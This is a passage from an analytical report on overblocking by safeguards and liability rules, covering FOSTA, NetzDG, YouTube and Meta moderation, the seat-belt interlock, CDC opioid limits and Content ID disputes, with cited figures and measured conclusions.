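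The researchers also surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen hosts and senders of notices. Most of the hosts received few notices and still had people check them, so the liability rules had not led every host to delete material automatically. But hosts feared American copyright damages, which they said could easily ruin a company. Some of the largest had gone beyond what the law required, for example by filtering uploads or letting trusted copyright owners remove material directly.

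### FOSTA and the end of Craigslist's personal ads

Outside copyright, American law long protected hosts far more generously. In the early 1990s a federal court held that the online service CompuServe was not liable for users' posts that it had not reviewed. A New York court then held that its competitor Prodigy could be liable because it did moderate posts. A host could therefore reduce its legal risk by not moderating at all. Congress ended this in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* explains that one part protects hosts when they leave users' material up, and another when they take it down in good faith.

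This kind of immunity removes the incentive for collateral censorship, but it also lets a host ignore serious harm. Backpage, a classified advertising website, was the largest American outlet for sex ads. Many came from adults who sold sex by choice, but a Senate investigation found that a significant number were connected with trafficking, some involving minors. Backpage deleted phrases such as "little girl" from advertisements, then published them. Three young women sued Backpage, saying they had been repeatedly raped as teenagers after traffickers advertised them on the site. They lost because of Section 230.

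Congress responded in 2018 by passing FOSTA, a law that removed the immunity for websites that knowingly assist sex trafficking and made it a crime to run a website with intent to promote prostitution. Only two senators voted against it.

Craigslist, another classified advertising site, closed its whole personals section in the week the Senate passed the bill. "We can't take such risk without jeopardizing all our other services," it said in a statement quoted by KQED. This is the reasoning in the payoff table. Craigslist didn't claim that many of the ads were illegal. The same week, Reddit banned its users from arranging paid sexual services and closed at least four forums, although it gave no reason, according to the Urban Justice Center. VerifyHim, a service that helped sex workers check clients, shut down some of its tools after the law passed. According to Brookings, a wide range of companies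 closed or limited services, including some that had little or nothing to do with trafficking.

The companies seem to have reacted to more than the text of the law. *FOSTA in Legal Context* (2021), a law review article, concludes that the practical consequences were much greater than the legal effects. On a strict reading, the change to Section 230 made little difference to immunity in most cases. But the article warns that the new criminal provisions could cover a lot of speech, so the companies' caution was not simply a misunderstanding. Lane and Olanrewaju (2025), in a critical review for the campaign group Fight for the Future, attribute the closures to the criminal penalties, the threat of ruinous lawsuits and the fact that platforms find it easier to overcomply.

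In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld FOSTA (Justia's *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. USA* (2023)). The court read the law narrowly, as not covering arguments for legal prostitution or education about the subject, according to Reason's *Court Says Prostitution Law Doesn't Violate First Amendment*. The ruling should reassure some hosts, but it came five years after Craigslist made its decision.

#### What happened to sex workers

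In *Erased* (2020), Blunt and Wolf surveyed 98 sex workers online and 38 who mostly worked on the street. Of the online group, 72.5% reported greater economic instability since April 2018, and about 81% had difficulty advertising. Many had used websites where sex workers warn each other about violent clients, and the law's vague terms can cover such sites. The street-based group, most of whom had no bank account, did not report the same immediate effects.

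In another survey, by the sex workers' group COYOTE RI, 11% of participants who had never worked on the street began to do so after FOSTA. Among trafficking survivors the figure was 17%, according to Reason's *Deplatforming Doesn't Make Sex Work Safer*.

Both surveys came from groups that opposed the law, and people it had hurt had more reason to take part. Neither had a comparison group. Blunt and Wolf also found that a third of the online group had at some point lost access to a payment service, but one respondent said this happened around 2015, well before FOSTA. The surveys are good evidence that many lawful or protective uses disappeared and that some people suffered badly as a result. They can't establish how many sex workers were affected across the country or whether trafficking rose or fell, although Blunt and Wolf suggest it rose.

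#### What the law was used for

FOSTA required the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to examine the results. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) found that prosecutors had brought one case under the new criminal provision in about three years. No court had awarded victims damages under it, and a judge had dismissed the only civil suit. Prosecutors had brought at least 11 cases against people who ran such websites between 2014 and 2020, mostly under older laws on racketeering and money laundering. They told GAO that FOSTA was still new and that the older laws worked well.

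A law can deter people without many prosecutions, so the single case under FOSTA doesn't prove that the law achieved nothing. Many operators of sex-ad websites shut down or suspended their American operations in 2018. Others moved their websites abroad, where American investigators had more trouble getting evidence. The FBI reported that it had become significantly less able to find victims and traffickers after Backpage closed, partly because Backpage had usually answered the FBI's legal requests.

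But federal authorities seized Backpage five days before FOSTA became law, and GAO says the later changes in the market cannot be attributed to one event or the other. This also limits what the law's critics can conclude, since the seizure may have caused much of the loss of income and safety reported in the surveys. Craigslist is the clearest case of collateral censorship because it closed its personals about two weeks before the seizure and named the bill as its reason.

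FOSTA's supporters were right that Section 230 had left some victims without a remedy. But by 2021 the law had not provided one, and people had begun losing lawful services before the president signed it.

### Germany and Britain

Critics expected Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) to cause overblocking on a much larger scale. From 2018 it required large social networks to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint. The law allowed fines of up to €50 million, but none for removing lawful posts. Yet the networks rejected most complaints. According to their own reports for the first half of 2018, YouTube removed about 27% of the items users complained about, Facebook about 21% and Twitter about 11%.

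One likely reason is that the fines were for systematic failures, so wrongly keeping a single post cost a network much less than in the payoff table. The figures rule out the crudest prediction, that networks would delete everything reported to them. They do not show how many removed posts were lawful, or how many posts the networks deleted under their own rules without counting them. In 2019 the German authorities fined Facebook €2 million for incomplete reporting.

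Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers small forums as well as large networks. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. During its consultation on the rules, Ofcom received Blunt and Wolf's survey as evidence of what had happened under FOSTA. In December 2024, three months before the first main duties took effect, the operator of LFGSS, a London cycling forum, announced plans to close it, citing the legal risk. A forum for hamster owners also closed.

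Ofcom told such operators that it would act proportionately and that small, low-risk services would not have to do much. That may be true, and a ruinous fine for a hamster forum is hard to imagine. But a volunteer who earns nothing from a forum loses no money by closing it, so even a small risk or a few evenings of paperwork can be reason enough to close it. The users bear most of the loss, although no filter has blocked a post. A handful of closures can't show how common this is.

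### Making the other mistake cost something

Legislators have tried to correct the imbalance by punishing people who send false complaints. Under American copyright law, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim can be liable for damages and legal costs. This threat stopped the researchers in the Oxford test, which is slight evidence that it works. In a later email, *more on copyright takedown experiment*, Ahlert (2004) stressed that European law had no comparable perjury provision. But Miller sent thousands of invalid requests under the American rules, and the penalty for knowingly false claims does not apply to people who honestly misunderstand copyright. Urban and colleagues recommended higher penalties and a lower standard of proof.

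The same law lets users send a counter-notice to get their material back. If the complainant doesn't sue, the host has to restore the material 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice. Hosts told Urban and colleagues that people rarely used the procedure, and the researchers found no counter-notices in their samples. A user whose host ignores a counter-notice would have to sue the host, and many hosts' terms of service try to exclude such claims. The delay alone makes the procedure useless for anything topical. A false complaint a week before an election would keep a campaign video offline until after the vote.

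Users can't contest a removal they don't know about. The Indian rules did not require companies to inform the author or give reasons. Of the three gambling-related websites, only one answered Dara's questions, and it had heard nothing from the search engine. The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires hosts to give users a statement of reasons when they remove something. This should make appeals easier, but it doesn't penalize hosts for wrong removals. If a host could comply by sending a standard sentence, its incentives would barely change.

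Penalizing hosts for wrongful removals would directly change their incentives. Nas proposed such a penalty, and also proposed giving customers at least three working days to reply before the host removed anything. In the invented example, a host that had to pay the author and readers their $500 would consult the lawyer. Verizon made small payments of this kind when it gave refunds for blocked email.

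Dara wanted to spare hosts the judgement. Under his proposal, a host would forward the complaint to the author and keep the material up if the author was willing to defend it in court. The host would need no lawyer and have no reason to guess. India did not move in that direction. Tech Policy Press' *How X's Failed Legal Challenge Reshapes Free Speech and State Power* describes a later government portal for takedown notices. The social network X argued, unsuccessfully, that the portal let millions of officials demand removals without a judge's approval.

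Safe harbours have probably had the largest effect, because hosts value the protection so highly. Those interviewed by Urban and colleagues considered it essential to their business. But under the copyright law, a host keeps its protection by removing what it is told to remove, so the safe harbour encourages deletion. Section 230 protects hosts without requiring removal, but it also shielded Backpage from lawsuits by people who were trafficked through its ads.

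A legislature has to decide who bears the loss while a complaint is unresolved. If the host must remove the material first, a false complaint can silence someone for weeks while the complainant risks almost nothing. If the material stays up until a court rules, someone's intimate pictures can remain online throughout the case. If the host is liable for both kinds of mistake, it may stop offering the service, as Craigslist did.

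## Tightening after an alarm and loosening again

FOSTA followed years of public anger about Backpage. Many safeguards become stricter this way, soon after an alarm and before anyone has measured what the new rule will block. That can be reasonable, because people may die while others wait for figures, but someone then has to check what the rule blocks. In four such cases, undoing the change took between a day and more than six years. In a fifth case, the alarm was about overblocking, and Meta decided in January 2025 to moderate less.

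### Google Shopping and the word "gun"

After a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, on 14 February 2018, critics complained that Google Shopping, a price-comparison service, still showed some weapon products, which Google had apparently banned in 2012. Within two weeks, searches containing the letters "gun" returned nothing. The Drinks Business (2018) reported that shoppers could no longer find Burgundy wine, glue guns, nail guns, water guns or the music of Guns N' Roses. Arsenal Football Club had also disappeared, so the filter probably looked for other weapon words too.

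The same substring error had kept a man from Scunthorpe off AOL 22 years earlier. The loss was small because ordinary Google searches still found the products, as Engadget (2018) pointed out, though they were less helpful for shopping. Nobody seems to have counted the sales that merchants lost.

Anyone could discover the fault by searching for "burgundy" and getting an empty page, and people were soon joking about it on social media. On the morning of Tuesday 27 February, searches for "Gundam", a Japanese animation series, found nothing. By two that afternoon they were working again, according to Business Insider. Google told the site that the problem was an error and that its policy had not changed. Engadget thought the company hadn't wanted to take chances. Both could be true, since a hastily introduced filter can easily contain an error.

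There are no figures for how many weapon listings the block removed, so its benefit is unknown. Four months later, Google tightened its advertising rules to ban ads for parts that enhance a gun's function and for instructions on assembling a gun, according to its *Updates to Dangerous products or services policy (June 2018)* (2018). The new rules described the banned goods instead of listing strings of letters, so they don't block ads for glue guns unless the software that enforces them goes back to matching strings.

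### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube's software normally finds videos that may break the rules and sends them to human reviewers. When the pandemic kept the reviewers at home in the spring of 2020, the company let software do some of their work, knowing that this would remove legitimate videos. It said in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that it had put the safety of the community first and that the alternative was to leave up more videos that broke its rules.

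The removal figures below come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. The figures for appeals and reinstatements come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, which gives first-quarter reinstatements only as about one-fourth of the second quarter's. The percentages are calculated from these numbers.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
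|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 40,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of removals appealed | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | about 24% | about 50% |

People appealed about the same share of removals as before, but they won twice as often. This is fairly strong evidence that the software was making more mistakes than the earlier mix of software and people. A more generous appeals process could also explain some of the change, because YouTube had assigned extra resources to appeals in advance, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that the company also narrowed its definition of an appeal in June 2020. If the first quarter's figure used the older, broader definition,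 the real rise in appeals was larger than the table shows.

The number of wrongly removed videos is much less certain, but it was at least about 161,000. It would have been around 5.6 million if the unappealed removals had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, but the true number is probably far lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The marginal test depends on the error rate among the 5.3 million additional removals, which YouTube didn't publish. The extra reinstatements amount to only 2.3% of those removals, which is a minimum for that error rate.

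In September 2020, about six months after the switch, YouTube said it would give human reviewers a larger role again. Its product chief, Neal Mohan, still defended the software, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020), which draws on a Financial Times report. Of the videos removed in the second quarter, 44% had no views and more than 70% had fewer than ten. Mohan took this as proof of how quickly the software worked. The low view counts also mean that most of the wrong removals probably made little difference to viewers, although they could still matter a lot to the person who had made the video.

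These numbers don't measure whether people saw more or less harmful material during those months. Claire Wardle of First Draft, a group that studied misinformation, said software had become good at recognizing violence and pornography but struggled with something like a rambling three-hour conspiracy video. If she was right, the software was weakest on the misinformation that worried people most in 2020.

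### The car that would not start

In the late 1960s American carmakers had to fit seat belts, but few people wore them. Surveys of cars from the 1968 to 1971 model years found 9 to 16% of drivers using only a lap belt and 1 to 6% using a lap and shoulder belt. Advertising campaigns had little effect. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, wanted airbags or automatic belts instead, but these were delayed. From January 1972 it required cars without either to have a light and a buzzer that stayed on for at least a minute if someone in front was unbelted. Drivers defeated the buzzer by tying a knot in the belt or fastening it and tucking it behind the seat.

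NHTSA's next interim measure, compulsory on new cars from 15 August 1973, was the ignition interlock. Sensors kept the engine from starting if somebody was sitting in a front seat whose belt was neither latched nor pulled out more than four inches. The belt had to be fastened after the person sat down, so people could no longer get around the system by leaving it permanently buckled.

Before requiring this nationwide, NHTSA had funded only one comparison, in rental cars. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a report Congress requested, presents the results alongside those of a survey Leon Robertson published in 1975. Robertson's observers recorded belt use at 138 sites in and around six cities.

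| System in the car | Belt use in the rental trial | Belt use on the road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 23% |
| Light and buzzer | 49 to 51% | 25 to 28% |
| Interlock | 56% | 59% |

The trial was misleading because it used rental cars, which people seldom tamper with. It found no significant difference between the buzzer and the interlock, which gave NHTSA little reason to prefer the interlock. In cars that people owned, however, the buzzer had almost no effect, while the interlock roughly doubled belt use. NHTSA's own survey of 19 cities found an even bigger rise, from about 28% to 67%. But a third of the drivers in the trial had said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car. Many owners later did, so belt use in cars with interlocks fell over time.

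It isn't obvious what counts as a false positive here, because driving without a belt was legal and an owner who objected to belts could say that every refusal to start was wrong. Other failures were clearly errors. According to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, the passenger seat's sensor could mistake a bag of groceries for a person. The car had a bypass button for such cases, but it sometimes failed too, leaving a belted driver with a car that would not start. The interlock also required a belt for moving the car a few yards. Carmakers had had only about six months to prepare. Nobody recorded how often any of this happened.

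Jerry Mashaw, a legal scholar who wrote a history of car safety regulation, says that members of Congress received more letters about the interlock than about President Nixon's firing of the Watergate prosecutor. On 27 October 1974, a little over fourteen months after the interlock rule took effect, a new law abolished it. The law also barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock again, or a buzzer lasting more than eight seconds.

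The replacement was a light and a short buzzer or chime. It made almost no difference in a 1976 NHTSA test on rental cars at Phoenix airport, where 13.1% of drivers with the new reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of those with no reminder. Belt use declined with each new model year from 1975 to 1977, according to Automotive Fleet, although NHTSA blamed awkward belt designs for some of the decline. By 1984 only 14% of people in the national survey were wearing belts. The rate reached 62% in 1992, after most states had made belts compulsory.

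The interlock was badly introduced, but repealing it may have been the bigger mistake. In 2002 NHTSA estimated that each additional percentage point of belt use saved 250 lives a year. Even if most owners had disconnected the interlock and it had permanently raised belt use by only ten points, it would have saved about 2,500 lives a year once every car had it. This figure is rough because the estimate comes from a later period, when belts were better. Congress could have kept the requirement for a belt but allowed drivers to start the engine or move slowly without one. Instead it made a stricter rule illegal, and when a petitioner asked NHTSA in 1998 to require longer reminders, the agency replied that it had no authority to do so.

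### Opioid doses

By 2016 American doctors had been prescribing large quantities of opioid painkillers for years, and more than 165,000 people had died from overdoses related to these medicines since 1999. In March that year the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, published a guideline for family doctors treating chronic pain. It compared different opioids by converting each dose to milligrams of morphine. Doctors were to take particular care before raising a dose to 50 milligrams a day, and to avoid raising it to 90 or more unless they could justify it.

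The guideline was voluntary and excluded cancer treatment and end-of-life care. Its figure of 90 milligrams applied to dose increases. For people already taking more than that, it advised doctors to discuss the risks and offer to reduce the dose slowly. But insurers, pharmacies and state legislatures needed a rule that a computer or an inspector could check. Many of them turned the 90 milligrams into a limit, because a number was much easier to check than whether a doctor had followed the instruction to "carefully justify" an increase. Some doctors then cut the doses of patients who had been stable for years, or stopped treating them.

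Insurance records show some of the harm. Tami Mark and William Parish (2019), in *Opioid medication discontinuation and risk of adverse opioid-related health care events*, followed 494 people in Vermont's Medicaid programme who stopped taking high doses of opioids between 2013 and 2017. At least half stopped without gradually reducing their dose, and 49% later had an opioid-related emergency visit or hospital stay. The guideline came out three years into this period, so it can't be responsible for all of these cases, but they show how dangerous stopping abruptly could be.

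A much larger study, *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioids* (Agnoli, Xing and colleagues, 2021), compared patients whose doses fell with others whose doses didn't. It used records from 2008 to 2019 for 113,618 people who had been on stable, high doses for a year, and counted a reduction of at least 15% as tapering. For every 100 patients followed for a year, there were 9.3 overdoses after tapering and 5.5 without it. The rates for mental health crises, such as suicide attempts, were 7.6 and 3.3.

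Doctors may have reduced doses because they already saw signs of trouble, and the researchers could adjust only for what was in the records, so the tapering probably doesn't account for all of the difference. But even part of it would be alarming, because the guideline's dose limit, introduced to prevent overdoses, may have been causing some of the deaths.

Patients and some doctors had complained from the start. In 2018 Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, dropped a plan for a hard limit at 90 milligrams after many objections. In March 2019 more than 300 health professionals, including three former White House drug policy chiefs, asked the CDC to correct the misuse of its guideline. The next month the Food and Drug Administration warned that sudden dose reductions could lead to severe withdrawal and suicide. Two weeks later Dowell, Haegerich and Chou, who wrote the guideline,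 published *No Shortcuts to Safer Opioid Prescribing* (2019), which listed hard limits and abrupt tapering among the policies that went beyond their recommendations.

The CDC replaced the guideline in November 2022. The new recommendations contain no 90-milligram figure, warn against stopping opioids abruptly and say they should not be applied as rigid standards. But the agency could not repeal the state laws and insurers' rules that had copied the old number, and each had to be changed separately.

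Doctors prescribed fewer opioids after 2016, continuing a decline that had begun around 2012, and deaths involving prescription opioids fell somewhat. But total opioid deaths rose from about 42,000 in 2016 to about 82,000 in 2022, mostly because of illegally made fentanyl. The limits can't be blamed for most of that increase, though some people who lost a prescription may have turned to illegal drugs. There is also no good evidence of how many deaths the limits prevented.

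### Meta decides to remove less

By the end of 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was removing millions of posts a day. In January 2025, under the slogan "More Speech and Fewer Mistakes", it announced that its automated systems would concentrate on illegal material and severe violations. For lesser violations, it would usually wait for somebody to report a post. It also relaxed some of its rules on hateful conduct. This time Meta was reacting to the number of mistakes it was making and to years of complaints about censorship, and its critics think Donald Trump's return to the White House strongly influenced the timing.

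Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one to two of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes, excluding its action against large spam attacks. The company had published removal totals for years without such a figure.

#### Fewer mistakes

Meta soon said it had halved its mistakes in the United States, and by the second quarter it had cut them by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). But a company can halve its mistakes without becoming more accurate if it removes half as much content, and Meta was removing much less. Its automatic removals in three areas covering violence, hate and bullying fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*.

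A better measure of accuracy is precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported worldwide precision for the first time, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Roughly one removal in ten was therefore still wrong, at the low end of the error estimate for December 2024. Removals may have become more accurate on average, but these figures don't prove it.

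They also don't make the number of mistakes small. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, an article for a conservative news site, gave Meta's totals for that quarter as 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 570,000 a day combined. Meta emphasized that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted.

Precision has improved somewhat since then. By the middle of 2026 it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The share of Instagram removals that were wrong had thus fallen from as much as 13% to 8%. However, a bug late in 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of false positives (Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026)).

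Meta calculates precision by having people check samples of its removals, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to settle disagreements. Meta says this measure covers most, but not yet all, of its enforcement. An average like this can hide lower precision for the penalties that hurt users most. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Meta's systems were deleting whole accounts by mistake. In November, Meta employees were complaining of wrongful deletions by its newer AI systems, according to *Meta-Beschäftigte werfen der KI-Moderation falsche Löschungen vor* (Dobler, 2026).

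#### More abuse, or more comments

Meta measures harm by prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. It reported that prevalence stayed much the same in most areas after the change. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted two early exceptions on Facebook, bullying and violent content. Violent and graphic content made up about 0.06% of views before the change and 0.20 to 0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the latest increase to world events, and it also changed how reviewers label samples over the same period, so the looser rules may not have caused the threefold rise.

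SMEX, a digital-rights group, made the more basic objection that prevalence counts only content that breaks the rules, which Meta had changed. An insult that was classed as hate speech in 2024 but permitted in 2025 drops out of the harm figures, even if twice as many people see it. Removing it in 2024 would not have counted as a mistake, because it broke the rules at the time.

Outside researchers can avoid this by applying one definition throughout. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for stricter moderation, collected nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the House of Representatives, half from each party, and used language models to find the abusive ones. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen After Meta Cuts Back* and Ynetnews give the counts. The rates are based on total comments, which rose from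 2.2 million to 5.6 million.

| | Six months before | Six months after | Per 10,000 comments, before | Per 10,000 comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Hateful comments | 6,900 | about 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | 109 | 139 |

Most of the tripling in abuse reported in headlines came from growth in comments of every kind; harmless comments more than doubled. As a share of comments, threats and hate rose by about two-thirds, while bullying did not rise. The increased share of threats and hate is the part that weaker moderation could most plausibly explain. Threats are also supposed to be among the severe violations that Meta still looks for.

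The raw counts matter too, because an increase in friendly comments does little to reassure politicians who are also receiving more threats. Each politician received an average of 18 threats in the first six months and 76 in the second. In a separate decision, Meta had also begun recommending more political posts, which probably brought in many of the extra comments.

The study has other weaknesses. The models were about 79% accurate, which presumably means people agreed with about four in five of their labels. The second period was the start of a new presidency, when political anger might have risen anyway. Meta questioned the conclusions and said hate speech had been stable throughout 2025. An earlier study, ADL's *Nearly Five-Fold Increase in Antisemitic Harassment on Facebook* (2025), found a steeper rise in comments aimed at Jewish members of Congress. UltraViolet's *New Report Finds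 Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* presents a survey by three campaign groups that also suggests that harm has increased, and it includes a call for an independent assessment. Such an assessment would be useful because everyone who has published figures so far had a position to defend.

#### Was the loosening worth it?

Meta's figures are enough for a rough version of the marginal test. In the three areas, Meta made 17.8 million fewer automatic removals in six months. If the removals it stopped making would have been as accurate as its average in December 2024, it avoided 1.8 to 3.6 million mistakes and left up 14 to 16 million posts that broke the old rules, or four to nine bad posts for each good one saved. The real ratio should be lower, since Meta presumably switched off its least reliable detectors first, and users reported some of the bad posts later. Even four to one may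 be acceptable if the bad posts are mild insults, but it plainly isn't if they are threats.

### What made reversal fast or slow

| Stricter rule | Time until reversal | Who noticed the loss | Planned end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping's word filter | About a day after the press reports | Shoppers | None announced |
| YouTube's automatic removals | About six months | Uploaders who appealed | Return of the reviewers |
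| Seat-belt interlock | Fourteen months | Buyers of new cars | "Interim", with no date |
| Opioid dose limits | Three years to the correction, more than six to the revision | Patients and their doctors | A promise to update, with no date |

Who lost out seems to have mattered a great deal. The interlock annoyed people who could afford a new car, presumably including some members of Congress. Patients on high doses of opioids were fewer, often ill, and easy to dismiss as addicts. Their doctors could be blamed for an overdose if they kept prescribing, but were unlikely to be blamed for a suicide months after they stopped. This gave doctors the same kind of incentive to stop prescribing that hosts have to delete doubtful posts.

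Good measurement helped YouTube reverse course quickly, because it counted appeals and published the results within two months of the quarter's end. But a fast reversal doesn't require good measurement. When Congress voted against the seat-belt interlock, it had thousands of letters from annoyed drivers and none from people whose lives the interlock had saved. Robertson's survey, the best evidence that the interlock worked, didn't appear until 1975, after the vote.

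A rule was also harder to loosen when many organizations had adopted it. Google could repair its filter on its own in an afternoon. The CDC had published one guideline, but by 2019 many laws, insurance policies and pharmacy systems included the dose limit, and the organizations responsible for them had no duty to follow the CDC when it changed its position.

None of these rules had a fixed review date, so these cases can't show how well such dates work. YouTube's came closest, because the reason for it would visibly disappear when the reviewers came back. York and McSherry had asked that automated moderation during the pandemic be temporary, and YouTube's largely was. The CDC had promised to study its guideline's effects, including unintended ones, and to revise it if necessary. It kept that promise, but a two-year deadline might have made it review the dose limits in 2018.

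### Emergency caution and failure to revisit

A strict rule can be right when somebody adopts it and wrong a month later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance of a new threat that would do $300,000 of damage a week, and that a rule that would stop it completely costs legitimate users $100,000 a week. The expected damage is $150,000 a week, so the rule is worth having. After four weeks, it turns out that the threat never existed. The rule has cost users $400,000 by then, but adopting it was still reasonable. If nobody reviews it for the remaining 48 weeks of the year, it will cost them another $4.8 million, which the original risk doesn't justify.

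YouTube's decision belongs mostly to the first kind. It had lost its reviewers, expected the errors, prepared for appeals and changed course when it could. NHTSA had a good reason to act because so few people wore seat belts, but it could have tried the interlock in a few thousand privately owned cars first. No emergency required Google to hide glue guns. The CDC's advice to be careful about raising doses was defensible given what the agency knew in 2016. The failure came afterwards, when others applied the number to patients it was never meant for and the agency took three years to object clearly.

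People blocked under a rule can also stay blocked after the rule changes, unless somebody reviews the old cases. At the end of 2025 Meta said it was checking accounts it had banned as dangerous, partly to make sure it was not still enforcing policies that no longer existed.

Whoever tightens a rule after an alarm has to decide what happens if nobody reviews it. If the rule expires on a set date, the harm may return because nobody reviewed the rule in time. If it stays in force until someone repeals it, the people it blocks first have to prove that it harms them. Patients in pain needed three years to get a correction.

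## What people do when they are wrongly blocked

Most people who are wrongly blocked can appeal, override the safeguard if that is possible, find a way around it, or give up, though patients whose doctors cut their opioid doses could do little except complain. The operator can count appeals and overrides, but it sees few workarounds and almost never learns that someone gave up, so its records tend to make the safeguard look more accurate than it is.

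### Disputing a copyright claim on YouTube

YouTube receives millions of disputes a year over Content ID, its system for finding copyrighted material in users' videos. Record labels, film studios and other large rights holders supply copies of their works. Software compares every upload with those copies, and a match normally produces a claim without human review. Rights holders choose in advance whether a claim blocks the video, diverts its advertising revenue to them or only tracks its viewing figures. They take the revenue in more than 90% of claims, so a wrong claim usually costs the uploader money but leaves the video online.

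An uploader can dispute a claim, but the dispute goes to the company that made the claim. According to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*, the claimant can release the claim, reinstate it, ask YouTube to remove the video, or do nothing for 30 days, after which the claim expires. If the claimant reinstates it, the uploader may be able to appeal, and the claimant then has seven days to respond. Appealing is risky because a claimant who rejects the appeal can file a formal removal request, and if the request is valid, YouTube deletes the video and gives the channel a copyright strike (YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim*). An uploader who contests the removal can get the video back unless the claimant goes to court.

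TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that rights holders made 2,502,941,368 claims that year, 14% more than the year before. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of the disputes. Those who lost and appealed won 75% of the time. Only 10,698 claims reached the point where the claimant had to sue, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

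The 0.51% doesn't show that more than 99% of claims were right, and the 67% doesn't show that two-thirds were wrong. Suppose for a moment that uploaders won exactly those disputes in which the claim was wrong. About 8.7 million claims, or 0.35% of the total, were then both wrong and successfully disputed. To get from there to the error rate, one has to know what share of wrong claims end in a successful dispute:

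error rate = 0.35% / share of wrong claims successfully disputed

| Share of wrong claims successfully disputed | Error rate among all claims | Wrong claims in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.35% | 8.7 million |
| 1 in 10 | 3.5% | 87 million |
| 1 in 100 | 35% | about 870 million |

The published figures are consistent with every row of the table. Nobody has measured the share in the first column, and it probably varies a lot with what the uploader stands to lose. Someone whose holiday video earns no money loses nothing when a record label claims the revenue. A copyright takedown request made through YouTube's public form removes the video, and uploaders challenge 9.9% of these removals, about 19 times the rate for Content ID claims. More frequent mistakes may explain part of that gap, since YouTube's reviewers judged over 6% of requests made through the form to be probable false claims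 of ownership.

The dispute rate is also a poor way to compare people with software. In 2024 uploaders disputed 1.13% of the claims rights holders made by hand and 0.54% of the automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. People may make more mistakes than the software, but they may also handle the cases where the law is least clear, such as a short clip in a review, and those would attract more disputes even if every claim were justified.

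The assumption behind the table is also doubtful. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* explains that a dispute counts as resolved in the uploader's favor if the claimant released the claim or failed to respond in time. A label could let a valid claim lapse because the video earns very little. In the other direction, claimants judge their own claims, so they presumably reject some disputes that have merit. The high success rate on appeal suggests this too, although only the more confident uploaders appeal.

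Finding the errors that nobody disputes requires testing the system with videos whose correct treatment is known. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert did this in *Out of Tune?* by uploading several thousand private videos. Content ID flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. The team considered the matching technology advanced and blamed the wrong flags largely on "copyright trolls", who claim music they have no right to. These percentages can't replace the missing error rate, because the researchers chose the music and most real claims may concern ordinary commercial songs. But they show that for some kinds of music a wrong claim is about as likely as not, which the 0.51% doesn't reflect.

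Unhappy customers can normally put pressure on a company by leaving. EFF pointed out in its response to YouTube's 2021 figures that creators can't do this because YouTube has, in practice, no competitor they could move to. Some complain in public instead. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) examines videos in which creators describe their copyright disputes and criticize YouTube's enforcement. Complaining publicly presumably works best for people who already have an audience.

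### Asking a librarian to unblock a page

The American law that made libraries install filters survived in court partly because adults could ask a librarian to switch them off. A trial court struck the law down in 2002. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), though only four justices signed the main opinion. In that opinion, Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that any constitutional concern about overblocking was "dispelled by the ease" with which patrons could have the filter disabled. The government's lawyer had assured the justices that an adult would not have to explain the request.

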